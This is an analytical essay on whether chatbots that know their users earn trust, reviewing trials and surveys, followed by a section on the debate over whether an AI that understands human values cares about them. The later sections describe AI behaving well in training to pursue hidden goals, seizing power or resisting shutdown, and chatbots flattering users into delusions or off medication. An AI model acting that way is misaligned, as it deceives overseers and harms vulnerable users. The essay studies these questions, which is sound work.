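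Accuracy can also feel sinister or miraculous when people can't see where the knowledge came from, and it seems less remarkable when they can. Jade calmed herself by deciding that the videos were based on advertisements and things she had interacted with before, and she could then go back to scrolling. Some creators of "meant for you" videos announce that they have used no hashtags, which seems to rule out an ordinary explanation and leave only fate, although the software can still use many other signals.

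When the source is hidden, the reaction may depend on what the message offers. The viewers who felt a video was meant for them had mostly received encouragement, whereas Jade's videos touched on private matters without giving her anything she had wanted.

Who gains from a profile also matters. Warshaw's volunteers were more willing to share one for event recommendations than in a job application, where an employer might use it against them. The numbers are small, and agreeing to share a profile is not the same as trusting the recipient. But their preference was sensible because it depended on the profile's likely use rather than its accuracy, which was the same in both cases.

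None of these studies varied consent, source, message and beneficiary separately, so nobody can yet say which matters most. They do suggest why the woman with the chatbot felt supported. She had asked for help with her budget, the chatbot mentioned her flat while it was helping, and no one was visibly selling anything. If a loan advertisement had mentioned the same fear, she might have covered her camera like Jade, even though the inference would have been equally accurate and could have come from the same company.

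Warmth and unease are therefore both unreliable guides to a system's intentions. Unease at least responds to some relevant facts, such as secret data collection. But a company can reduce it by changing a message's tone or explaining where some of the information came from, without changing what it does with the data.

### Predicted attention and considered preference

A feed can predict a user's behaviour perfectly and still serve them badly. Suppose a feed has three videos to show the woman and ranks them by predicted watch time. The next day, someone asks her how glad she is to have seen each one. The numbers are invented.

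| Video | Predicted viewing | Actual viewing | Her rating the next day, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families who lost their homes overnight | 55 seconds | 55 seconds | 2 |
| A comedian's tour of a tiny flat | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 6 |
| How to ask a landlord for more time to pay | 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 9 |

A video feed can predict without error what a user will watch and still put first the video she is least glad to have seen. For example, it may have correctly learned that she can't look away from stories about eviction. She might feel that the feed understands what she is going through, but a feed that ranked the videos by her considered opinion would reverse the order.

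The company has a reason to prefer the first ranking. Ankolika De, one of Cotter's co-authors, told Penn State News that platforms keep their algorithms secret because they depend on those algorithms to target advertising and to engage and keep users. According to the 2022 paper on conspirituality, good timing also helps advertisers reach people when they are ready to buy, which for the woman might be straight after a video about eviction.

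*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) compared the tweets that the engagement-based algorithm on Twitter (now X) chose for users with the most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm showed them more emotionally charged tweets and more hostility towards the other political side, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side. The algorithm selected tweets that users were likely to respond to, but they did not prefer the political tweets it selected.

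Users who try to correct a feed may not succeed. Hannes, a journalist in Schellewald's study, pressed TikTok's "Not interested" button on videos he disliked and saw no improvement. He laughed and said that having to keep pressing it probably meant it didn't work. Gretta, an accountant, noticed that the feed seemed to forget her preferences over the weekend, and gave it time to learn them again. Neither could inspect the objective the software was pursuing with what it learned.

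Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by users' stated preferences. This reduced angry and hostile content, but it might also have reinforced echo chambers by showing people less from those they disagree with. A feed that gave users exactly what they asked for could still leave out things they would be better off knowing.

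## Experiments with chatbots that know their users

In trials published in 2025 and 2026, researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot that knew them or one that didn't. People noticed that a chatbot was adapting to them, but they mostly didn't like or trust it more as a result. Many people expect a chatbot's memory to make users fonder of it. Krueger and Osler (2025), for example, predict in *AI Gossip* that memory features will deepen the connection people feel with chatbots. Surveys also give a different impression from the trials, because people who find their chatbot more personal tend to trust it more.

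### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Each day had a set topic. The third day's was boundaries with someone who drained the participant's energy, and the fifth day's was planning a difficult conversation. The researchers preregistered the trial, publishing their main questions and planned analyses in advance.

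Everyone first filled in a questionnaire, which typically took 26 minutes and covered their personality, values, politics, health, hobbies and recent life events. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. The control chatbot started afresh every day. The memory chatbot received a summary of the person's earlier conversations in the trial, and the survey chatbot received a profile that another AI had written from the questionnaire. Both personalised chatbots had instructions to use this information without announcing it. If a user liked quiet places, the chatbot might suggest the library as a quiet spot to study, but it shouldn't mention the user's preference.

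The table compares each personalised chatbot with the control. Each number is d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| What participants rated or did | Memory | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| How personalised the chatbot was, and how well it knew them | +0.67 | +0.79 |
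| How close they felt to it, over the five days | +0.03 | +0.08 |
| How competent it was, on the first day | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| How friendly, kind and pleasant it was | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| How creepy it was | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Willingness to act on its advice, on the first day | −0.35 | −0.41 |
| Impossible suggestions accepted in a later task | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Plausible suggestions accepted in the same task | +0.17 | +0.10 |

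The differences in personalisation and in willingness to act on advice were statistically significant for both chatbots. The memory chatbot's result for plausible suggestions was also statistically significant. The other differences could be due to chance.

Participants could tell when a chatbot knew them. If you picked one person at random from the survey group and one from the control group, the first would have rated personalisation higher about 71% of the time, assuming the ratings follow bell curves. For the memory group, the figure is about 68%. But people didn't see the chatbot as kinder or more competent when it knew them.

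The kindness rating is the closest the trial came to measuring belief in benevolence, though a person can find a chatbot's manner kind without believing it has goodwill towards them. Participants rated the chatbot on five-point scales, such as unkind to kind and awful to nice, and the researchers combined the answers. The estimates are fairly precise and make it unlikely that either kind of personalisation raised the rating by more than about 0.06 points. The rating may have had little room to rise if nearly everyone already thought the chatbot was very kind.

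Participants in all three groups came to feel closer to their chatbots, including the control group, whose chatbot kept no information about them from one day to the next. They rated closeness by choosing from seven pictures of two overlapping circles, one for themselves and one for the chatbot, and their ratings rose by about 0.15 of a step per session. All three groups also came to see the chatbots as more competent and useful. The woman with the loan could therefore have grown attached to her chatbot just by talking to it for a year, and then attributed the attachment to its insight.

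### Taking the chatbot's advice

On the first day, participants with a personalised chatbot were less willing to act on its advice, by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale in the memory group and 0.39 in the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them before they have built any rapport with it.

This explanation doesn't fit the memory group, because on the first day its chatbot had no earlier conversations to remember. It differed from the control chatbot only in its instructions, and Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these may explain the result. The survey chatbot had much the same instructions. If those instructions lowered willingness by 0.34 in both groups, the profile accounts for only about 0.05 of the survey group's gap.

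The d values for this question are also larger than the usual method would give, because the researchers divided by the variation that remained after allowing for stable differences between people. Dividing by the full variation would make both gaps about a quarter of a standard deviation. Both gaps shrank during the week, and the survey group's had roughly halved by the last day.

After the final conversation, participants had to list up to 20 possible uses for a paperclip. An AI assistant offered 20 suggestions they could copy. Ten were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal, and participants believed that including an impossible use would cost them a bonus. Those who had used a personalised chatbot did not accept significantly more of the impossible suggestions.

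On average, the memory group accepted 0.48 more of the ten plausible suggestions. If memory had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 2.7% of the time. But the researchers had not committed to this test in advance, and they made many such exploratory comparisons without correcting for their number. Copying a good suggestion is also sensible. If the memory group had been deferring blindly, they should have copied more of the bad suggestions too.

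Some exploratory results suggest that personalisation did not increase trust. At the end of the trial, both personalised groups agreed slightly less than the control group that it is acceptable to seek advice from chatbots. The memory group also agreed less that it is acceptable to seek emotional support and care from them. These differences were small (d between 0.16 and 0.23).

Memory may have led people to reveal more. An AI counted the feelings, opinions, experiences and facts about themselves that participants mentioned, and the average was 3.34 in the memory group and 3.04 in the control group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the count rose significantly faster from day to day in the memory group. Participants in that group did not describe their conversations as deeper or more intimate than the control group did. If the effect is real, users will give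 a chatbot with memory more information about themselves to store, perhaps without noticing.

Akbulut and colleagues are inconsistent about whether personalisation makes people uneasy. In a figure caption, they write that memory made the chatbot seem less creepy and that the survey profile may have increased regret about sharing information, but in the text they report that neither difference is significant. In an appendix, they adjust for how often people use other chatbots, which lowers the p-value for creepiness from 0.150 to 0.098, still not significant. The trial is therefore not good evidence that memory either calms or unsettles people.

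### A friend or a tool

An earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Akbulut and colleagues, did find that memory changed how people saw a chatbot. The researchers mainly varied how strongly the chatbot tried to form a relationship with its users, but they also varied whether it had access to earlier conversations. Access made people more likely to see the AI as a friend rather than a tool, and more inclined to think that AI in general is conscious. It did not make the chatbot more engaging or likeable, and it had no effect on users' social and emotional health.

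Among these trials, this is the best evidence that being known by a chatbot can affect beliefs about what it is. People usually expect a friend to wish them well, so someone who sees an AI as a friend may be more likely to believe in its goodwill. But "friend" can also describe an AI that is good company, and someone can see an AI as more than a tool without thinking it benevolent. In the DeepMind trial, personalisation did not change how acceptable people found friendships with AI. The two results are compatible, because someone can see their own chatbot as a friend without approving of such friendships in general.

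### Arguments tailored to the listener

Trust in a chatbot matters most when it contradicts someone else. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the United Kingdom whether to approve a budget for a flood barrier in an invented city. The budget followed experts' advice to set aside money for the barrier's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants also rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

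All the assistants made the same arguments, but some offered to explain them in terms of the participant's work, studies or hobbies, and used analogies from those fields. Some had a warm style, with emojis and praise for the participant's questions. Each participant was randomly assigned an assistant with one, both or neither of these features.

The plain assistant, with no tailoring or warmth, reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding only tailoring weakened its effect by about 7 points out of 100, and so did adding only warmth. An assistant with both features was about as persuasive as the plain one (3.6 points less, which could be chance). Yazan and colleagues suggest that the references to people's backgrounds may have diluted the arguments. These references made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget.

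The participants' decisions depended much less on the assistant's style. In each of the four groups, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it afterwards, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it later approved it. So most people who had sided with the experts changed their minds, even when the assistant made no reference to who they were. The city was fictional and the participants had nothing at stake, which probably made it easier to switch.

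The researchers also used questions adapted from Komiak and Benbasat to measure two kinds of trust: comfort in relying on the assistant and belief in its competence. To estimate how much tailoring persuaded people by increasing their trust, they multiplied its effect on trust by the strength of the link between trust and persuasion. The product was close to zero for both kinds. People who thought the assistant competent were more likely to follow it, but tailoring didn't make it seem more competent. Tailoring did make the assistant with the neutral style seem somewhat warmer, but people didn't trust it more.

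People who said they knew more about AI thought the assistant was less competent but were more likely to follow its advice. Yazan and colleagues offer two untested explanations. These people may have overrated their ability to judge the assistant's arguments, or they may have used its advice strategically without thinking highly of it.

In *The Bots of Persuasion* by Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), 360 people talked to chatbots about giving to charity. Pessimistic chatbots seemed less trustworthy and less competent than optimistic ones, yet people who talked to them tended to donate more. A chatbot that knows its user could likewise influence her without first gaining her trust, so a lack of effect on trust is only partly reassuring.

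### Does personalisation persuade?

Other researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether tailoring makes AI more persuasive. According to Yazan and colleagues, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than humans on a wide range of political topics. The tailored persuasion worked on people with weak or moderately strong opinions, but not on those with strong personal feelings. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Matz and colleagues (2024) in which messages ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than generic ones and increased how much people were willing to pay or donate.

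Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found little benefit from personalisation in a much larger study of political persuasion, with 77,000 participants. Yazan and colleagues describe it as ineffective, while Akbulut and colleagues describe its effect as small compared with those of model size, training and rhetorical strategy. Either way, a company that wanted to change people's political views would have gained more by improving the model or its arguments than by giving it information about the people it was addressing.

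The studies conflict partly because they used different comparisons. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which every participant talked to a chatbot that knew their political preferences. When the researchers looked back over the conversations, personalisation appeared to be the most effective strategy. They then ran a fourth experiment that included a group without personalisation, and found that personalisation made no significant difference. Yazan and colleagues conclude that some studies may have credited personalisation with effects that had other causes.

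The kind of information may matter too. Teeny and Matz (2024) argue that we shouldn't expect tailoring a message to someone's age or job to work if that person cares little about these, and that personality or moral values would be a better basis. The flood barrier experiment used jobs, studies and hobbies, so it doesn't test this idea. A message that fits someone's values might also persuade them because it raises a point they care about, whatever they think of the source, so even a clear benefit from personalisation would not show that people had mistaken knowledge for goodwill.

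### Chatbots told to be understanding

A chatbot can seem understanding without any stored information about its user. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) told a chatbot to express minimal, medium or maximal levels of cognitive empathy (grasping the user's perspective) and of affective empathy (sharing the user's feelings). Fifty-seven people tried every combination while discussing an assigned topic such as biology or relationships. Another 58 talked to chatbots that varied in warmth and competence instead.

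Participants gave ratings from 1 to 7. The table shows how much these changed when a quality went from minimal to maximal.

| Quality in the instructions | Trust | Perceived competence | Perceived warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.31 | +2.97 | +0.86 |
| Warmth | +0.60 | +0.40 | +2.83 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.80 | +0.32 |
| Affective empathy | No significant effect | −0.25 (not significant) | +1.31 |

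Participants trusted a chatbot more when it showed more cognitive empathy, but not when it only seemed to share their feelings. The instructions to show cognitive empathy raised the chatbot's perceived competence (0.80) much more than its perceived ability to take the user's perspective (0.31). Participants may therefore have trusted it because its answers were more useful, which would be reasonable, rather than because they felt it understood them.

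The result in the first row of the table is closer to the mistake. Chatbots instructed to be more competent also seemed warmer, by almost a full point. This looks like the halo effect, although a chatbot instructed to seem incompetent may also write less warmly. Kadambi and colleagues measured trust with a single question that didn't separate goodwill from reliability, so the experiment can't show whether the warmer chatbots also seemed better intentioned.

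Most of the gain in trust came from the step between the minimal and medium levels. Raising cognitive empathy from minimal to medium increased trust by 0.53 points, and raising it from medium to maximal added nothing. For competence, the same two steps added 1.97 and 0.34 points. The control chatbot in the DeepMind trial was an ordinary, helpful assistant, probably well above the minimal level. If trust levels off in the same way as a chatbot gets to know its user, personalising an already good chatbot would add little trust.

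### What users report in surveys

*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who had used AI chatbots for emotional support. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about their chatbot's personalisation, privacy, human-like qualities and bias, and about their trust in it.

People who found their chatbot more personalised trusted it more. With the other qualities held constant, people who scored one standard deviation higher on personalisation scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on trust. Privacy was more strongly linked to trust (0.49), and human-like qualities were less strongly linked (0.15). The link between personalisation and trust was strongest in France, Germany and the Netherlands, and was not significant in the United Kingdom or the United States.

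Among people without a college degree and those over 45, how often they used the chatbot was significantly linked to the benefits they saw in it, but not to their trust in it. Many of these people apparently use AI for emotional support because it is available and doesn't judge them, whether or not they trust it.

Komiak and Benbasat found a similar link between personalisation and trust in shopping agents two decades earlier. A few experiments have produced results consistent with the surveys. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite work by Qin and colleagues (2024) in which personalised health advice from AI increased trust, though Yazan and colleagues list the same work among studies in which researchers had trouble getting personalisation to work as intended.

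### Why surveys and trials disagree

Trust may come before personalisation, as it may have with Komiak and Benbasat's shopping agents. People who trust a chatbot tell it more, so its replies become more personal. A survey that asks about both at once can't show which came first. A randomised trial assigns the personalised chatbot by chance, so people's earlier trust can't affect who gets it.

The control group in the DeepMind trial could be used to check this. People in that group also rated how well their chatbot knew them, though the chatbot had no information from the questionnaire or earlier days. If those who felt better known also felt closer to the chatbot, stored knowledge could not be the reason. The researchers have these answers but do not report this comparison.

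Surveys can also produce a link just by asking about everything in the same way. Suppose that half of the variation in people's ratings of personalisation comes from how much they like their chatbot overall, and that the same is true of their ratings of trust. Suppose the other half of each is unrelated. The two ratings will then have a correlation of 0.5, even though neither affects the other:

√0.5 × √0.5 = 0.5

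Amat-Lefort and colleagues estimate that the seven qualities they measured were all correlated with one another, at between 0.61 and 0.82 in strength. Some of these links are surely real, but it would be surprising if people's general opinion of the chatbot had no part in them. The researchers adjusted for several of the qualities at once, which helps only if the questions about those qualities captured that general opinion well.

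Another possibility is that the trials didn't personalise the chatbots enough. Suppose the survey's figure of 0.26 is entirely cause and effect. In the DeepMind trial, the memory chatbot raised felt personalisation by 0.67 standard deviations and the survey chatbot by 0.79. Trust should then have risen by

0.67 × 0.26 ≈ 0.17 and 0.79 × 0.26 ≈ 0.21

standard deviations. The researchers had planned the trial to detect effects of 0.30 or more, so it could have missed effects of this size. It also had no direct measure of trust. But the combined rating for being friendly, kind and pleasant probably rose by no more than 0.12 standard deviations in either group, which is less than the survey would predict if personalisation affected liking as much as trust.

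Participants noticed the personalisation even more in the flood barrier experiment, where tailoring raised their ratings of it by about 1.1 standard deviations. Trust should then have risen by about 0.3, but belief in the assistant's competence was slightly, though not significantly, lower with tailoring. A lack of noticeable personalisation therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The personalisation was weak in a different sense, because the chatbots mostly repeated what people had just told them. An assistant that mentions you are a nurse because you told it so ten minutes ago has shown no insight. The personalised chatbots in the DeepMind trial were supposed to use only the information they had been given and not speculate beyond it, so they would not have been expected to bring up a fear that a participant had never mentioned.

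Finally, the trials were short. By the last day of the DeepMind trial, the memory chatbot had notes from four conversations totaling 60 to 80 minutes. Survey respondents may have used their chatbots for months. Closeness grew at about the same rate with and without memory, which doesn't suggest that a gap would widen later, but a five-day trial can't rule that out. But a longer trial might not change much if people judge chatbots as early as Komiak's shoppers judged their agents.

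Reverse causation and shared method probably explain much of the link in the surveys. The trials are better evidence about whether personalisation causes trust, but they tested only mild personalisation over a few days. Neither kind of study rules out a stronger effect on someone like the woman with the loan.

### Experiments still to be done

These trials measured closeness, kindness, competence, comfort and willingness to take advice. None included a direct question about whether participants thought a chatbot that knew them wanted what was good for them, or whether it would put its company's profits first.

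The trials also didn't measure how accurate the chatbots' models of their users were. Peng and colleagues' digital twins gained little accuracy from over 500 answers, so a 26-minute questionnaire may not have helped the survey chatbot predict people much. A much more accurate system might notice patterns that users had missed and be right about them week after week. Akbulut and colleagues mention email archives, browsing history and calendars as richer sources that could have different effects. They also warn that a chatbot that knows someone's views could use them to offer agreeable advice, which would make it hard to separate the effects of being known and being flattered.

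An average effect of zero can also hide opposite reactions. If personalisation raised trust by 0.3 standard deviations in half of the participants and lowered it by the same amount in the other half, the trial would find no average difference between the groups. This could happen because some people react to an accurate profile with delight and others with alarm. To detect it, researchers could check whether ratings vary more among people with a personalised chatbot, or ask participants beforehand how they feel about being profiled.

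Detecting small effects will require larger trials than DeepMind's, which had roughly 330 people in each group. Researchers would need about 1,570 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. An effect that small would hardly matter for one person choosing a loan, but it could matter for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

Researchers also need to give participants something to lose. The flood barrier experiment had no right answer, and the suggestions in the paperclip task were unrelated to the chatbot's information about participants. A more realistic trial could let participants spend their own payment by following advice from a chatbot that has been right about them all week.

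## Understanding human values and caring about them

The woman's chatbot has a model of one person. AI researchers have long argued about the same inference on a larger scale, asking whether an AI's understanding of what people in general value is evidence that it will act on those values. They mostly use "cares" to refer to what an AI's choices aim at, not to whether it feels anything.

### The genie that knows

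Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" begins with someone who asks a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to fulfil their values. The result is a disaster, and the person can't see why, since a superintelligence would be too clever to misunderstand the request and too powerful to fail, and nobody had built this one to hate people. Bensinger answers that the AI understood the request but was pursuing something else.

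He was replying to people who thought programmers could tell an AI to do what they mean and leave it to work out the details. He objected mainly that programmers have to give an AI its goal while it is still fairly simple, before it can grasp what they mean, so they must describe the goal using criteria of their own. If the criteria are slightly wrong, the AI will pursue the wrong thing. Later, it may understand the programmers' intentions better than they do, and even predict that they would regret the goal they gave it. But that prediction gives it no reason to change its goal unless the goal already refers to what they intended.

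On this view, a capable AI will learn what people value much as it learns chemistry, because the knowledge is useful for almost any goal. An AI that wasn't benevolent would then be about as likely to have this knowledge as one that was, so the knowledge would be almost no evidence of benevolence.

People who are impressed by how well an AI understands human values may be making any of three claims:

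1. An AI has to understand human values to be benevolent.
2. Understanding them makes benevolence easier to train.
3. Understanding them shows that the AI is already benevolent.

In his essay, Bensinger mainly argues that an AI's understanding of human values doesn't show that it is benevolent. He also gives reason to doubt that this understanding helps with training, because in his story the AI gains it too late for that.

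Hardly anyone disputes that benevolence requires some understanding. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a machine that can bring about any outcome but has no model of what its user wants. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user sets the machine to move her as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". That standard may be too strict for an adviser that can ask questions when unsure, but an adviser with no idea what is good for people couldn't reliably act for their good.

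### Barnett's argument

By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer ordinary moral questions sensibly, and it generally did what users meant instead of what they literally typed. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argues that this should have made researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more optimistic. Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Nate Soares worked at MIRI, which had warned about advanced AI for years.

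Barnett's argument is about value identification, a task between understanding human values and caring about them. It means producing an explicit function that shows people how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person could judge it. An AI might understand human values without providing such a function, since it could lie or stay silent. GPT-4 comes close to providing one because people can ask it whether an outcome is good and usually get a reasonable answer. Barnett says at the outset that he isn't claiming that MIRI thought AIs would fail to understand human values, or arguing that GPT-4 cares about them.

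According to Barnett, MIRI expected that obtaining this function and getting an AI to pursue it would both be hard. He quotes a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described a scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse gets a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett doesn't expect AIs like GPT-4 to fail so dramatically at such a task, and he concludes that obtaining the function has turned out to be easier than MIRI thought.

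### What MIRI says it meant

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's essay that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what humans approve of. He distinguishes what an AI can predict from what it prefers. He says the complexity of human values matters because developers would have to get all of it into the AI's preferences. He compares progress on prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need good bearings, but a lack of them isn't what stops people from building one. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI must understand human values to be benevolent, but thinks this understanding removes little of the difficulty of making it benevolent.

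Soares, whom Barnett quotes in a footnote, remembers the old argument the same way. An AI could learn about human values by reading Wikipedia and watching some humans, "but the hard bit is in making it care". Bensinger added that the broom in *Fantasia* has the wrong goal, not the wrong beliefs. The scene was meant to show how hard it is to define even a simple task that an AI can pursue as far as possible without doing harm.

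Barnett replied that he had never said MIRI held the view Yudkowsky was denying. He thought Yudkowsky was responding to a "stock character" who represented other people's cruder arguments. He still maintained that MIRI had treated writing down human values as a serious problem, separate from making an AI care about them.

Older writing supports part of each account. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion from before chatbots like ChatGPT, describes Yudkowsky's view that an AI programmed to make humans happy might put everyone on a dopamine drip while fully understanding that its programmers didn't want this. That fits MIRI's account of what it expected from a superintelligence. In 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his story about the burning building, explaining that it is about how complex human values are, not what an AI could predict.

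But Barnett also found that in 2010 Yudkowsky had praised another person's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger acknowledges that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to become so good with language so early. So MIRI's researchers were surprised by when AI achieved this understanding, but not that it could. The remaining disagreement is over how much the early arrival helps.

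In the same discussion, one commenter suggested that a short piece of code could now tell a powerful AI to ask GPT what is good. Another replied that the code could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, which nobody would call a solution. A third thought a language model inside the AI would be much better than a phone call, because it could follow the AI's whole train of thought at full speed. That would make the advice better informed, but the AI would still have to want to follow it.

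### Learning facts and acquiring goals

Bensinger gave a reason to expect that an AI could understand human values without caring about them. False beliefs lead an AI to make noticeable mistakes, and an AI that reasons badly about human psychology will probably reason badly about other subjects too. But an AI that places no value on human welfare needn't be any worse at astrophysics. Training an AI to be capable will therefore tend to correct its beliefs about human values without giving it those values.

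One commenter objected that developers can also train against bad preferences. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, an AI that behaves badly will lose as many points as one that gets its facts wrong. Bensinger replied with an imaginary AI whose developers want it to make as many diamonds as possible. Suppose it ends up wanting to calculate digits of pi, but believes that making diamonds for now is the best way to achieve that. It will behave just like the AI its developers intended, so training will reward both equally. The commenter was unconvinced, and expected increasingly detailed feedback to teach an AI the finer points of good conduct once it had learned the basics.

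Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, joined the discussion with a more mathematical version of the problem. The better an AI's model of the world, the less extra information is needed to specify human values as a goal. But the same is true of any other goal, so the difference between the two amounts is what matters. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the rival goal is to predict text accurately, and each extra bit of information (one yes-or-no choice) that a goal requires halves the chance that training will settle on it.

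| The AI's model of the world | Bits needed for human welfare | Bits needed for prediction | Odds in favour of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 110 | 100 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1 |
| Good | 30 | 20 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1 |
| Good, and especially rich in human concepts | 21 | 20 | 2¹ = 2 to 1 |

From the first row to the second, human welfare becomes much easier to specify but no more likely to become the AI's goal. It is more likely to become the goal in the third row because the gap between the two goals has narrowed. Hubinger also worries that a great many long-term goals would lead an AI to behave well in training so that it could pursue them later. Even if each of these goals is unlikely, an AI might be more likely to end up with one of them than with the goal its developers intended.

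An AI's understanding of human values can make benevolence easier to train, but only if it helps more with benevolence than with the alternatives. GPT-4's accuracy on moral questions doesn't establish whether understanding helps in this way.

### Values learned early

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that understanding human values helps an AI come to care about them. Their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" holds that human values are simple enough for children to learn within a few years, and that an AI will learn them early. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), a critique of the essay, quotes their conclusion that an AI that learns morality first "will want to help us ensure it stays moral" as it grows more powerful.

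Language models are developed in the opposite order to the genie in Bensinger's story. A model first learns from a vast amount of human writing, and developers then train it to behave as they want. By then, it already has concepts such as honesty and harm, which developers can use in this training. The genie's developers would have had to define those concepts themselves.

Soares rejected Belrose and Pope's argument in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), which he wrote after only skimming their essay. He accused them of confusing an AI's ability to work out what humans want with its caring about it. Pope replied that Soares had misunderstood them. He said they were arguing that human values are easy to connect to a system's decisions, so an AI would come to act on those values before it became capable enough to destroy civilisation. Because this argument is about training, repeating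 that an AI can understand human values without caring about them does not answer it.

A language model's ability to judge moral questions, which Belrose and Pope cite, is evidence that it learned moral concepts early, but not direct evidence that those concepts came to control its decisions. The critique also argues that good values might not last even if they did form early. As training produces more capable ways of solving problems inside the model, training doesn't particularly favor keeping the old goals, because a system with different goals could earn the same score.

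Soares gives another reason why an AI that learns to think like a human might not acquire human motives. If developers trained an AI to think like the mathematician John von Neumann, it might use his habits of thought to notice that it isn't human, and then ask what it really wants and how far that overlaps with what its developers want. A human and an AI could reason the same way and reach different conclusions if they started with different motives.

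Both sides also argue about evolution. Humans know that natural selection favours leaving descendants, but they invented birth control. Soares sees this as an example of a training process whose products understand its aim without sharing it. Pope thinks evolution and AI training work too differently for the comparison to be useful. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that evolution couldn't have made humans directly desire genetic fitness, because until recently they had no such concept. A language model, by contrast, acquires the concept of helpfulness long before its training is finished.

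How far any of this applies to future AI depends on how developers build it. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Steve Byrnes says that much of the optimists' case sounds plausible for systems trained like today's language models, though he finds some pessimistic accounts plausible too. Before developers adjust its behaviour, a language model writes the text it predicts will come next, so its predictions and actions are not clearly separate. Byrnes expects the most powerful AI to work more like a brain, with separate machinery for expectations and desires. A person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it. If he is right, language models will provide little evidence about whether future AI will care about human values.

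### How exact do an AI's motives have to be?

Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic partly because they think slightly wrong values could be disastrous. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except a liking for novelty. It might make people repeat the same "best" day forever. They also warn against assuming that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is 95% nice, since it could have many other reasons for acting that way.

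Carlsmith agrees that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals could be disastrous if it had enough power to pursue them to the limit, but he thinks they demand too much. In his view, developers could instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power or resist being switched off. Its motives would mostly concern which actions are acceptable, as when an honest person refuses to lie even though lying would bring about a good result.

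An AI's motives might not need to match human ones exactly for it to be safe. Carlsmith imagines one AI with the human concept of honesty and another with a slightly different concept, "schmonesty". Both are honest in training, but they would behave differently in some other situations. The difference is dangerous only if it leads to a catastrophe in a situation the AI actually meets. Similarly, an image classifier can misclassify odd pictures that wouldn't confuse a human and still be reliable enough at recognising cats.

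A small difference in concepts could still cost the woman with the loan money. A chatbot committed to schmonesty might never tell her anything false, yet still leave out the cheaper loan. Carlsmith asks what it would take to avoid a catastrophe, and avoiding one is a lower standard than acting for her good.

Carlsmith thinks the early arrival of human concepts makes it more likely that they will shape an AI's motives. He doesn't treat their presence as proof that they have. He also gives reasons why his proposal might fail. An AI that refuses to lie might find a way to seize power without lying, and one that must pursue a long-term goal on someone's behalf will constantly run up against its own restrictions. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange motives in AIs smarter than humans, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work. (He was about to join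 the AI company Anthropic when he wrote this, and says that he was speaking only for himself.)

### A chatbot that gives good advice and ignores it

Yudkowsky and Soares use existing chatbots as an example of knowing without caring. Their *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025) collects news reports of people who developed delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots. When asked, ChatGPT will say that encouraging a delusion is wrong, and it can explain how to avoid doing so. Yet it told some users that they were brilliant and had discovered something important, and kept doing so as they lost touch with reality. In *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, they add that ChatGPT seems to understand that people with psychosis should take their medication, but has talked some out of taking it.

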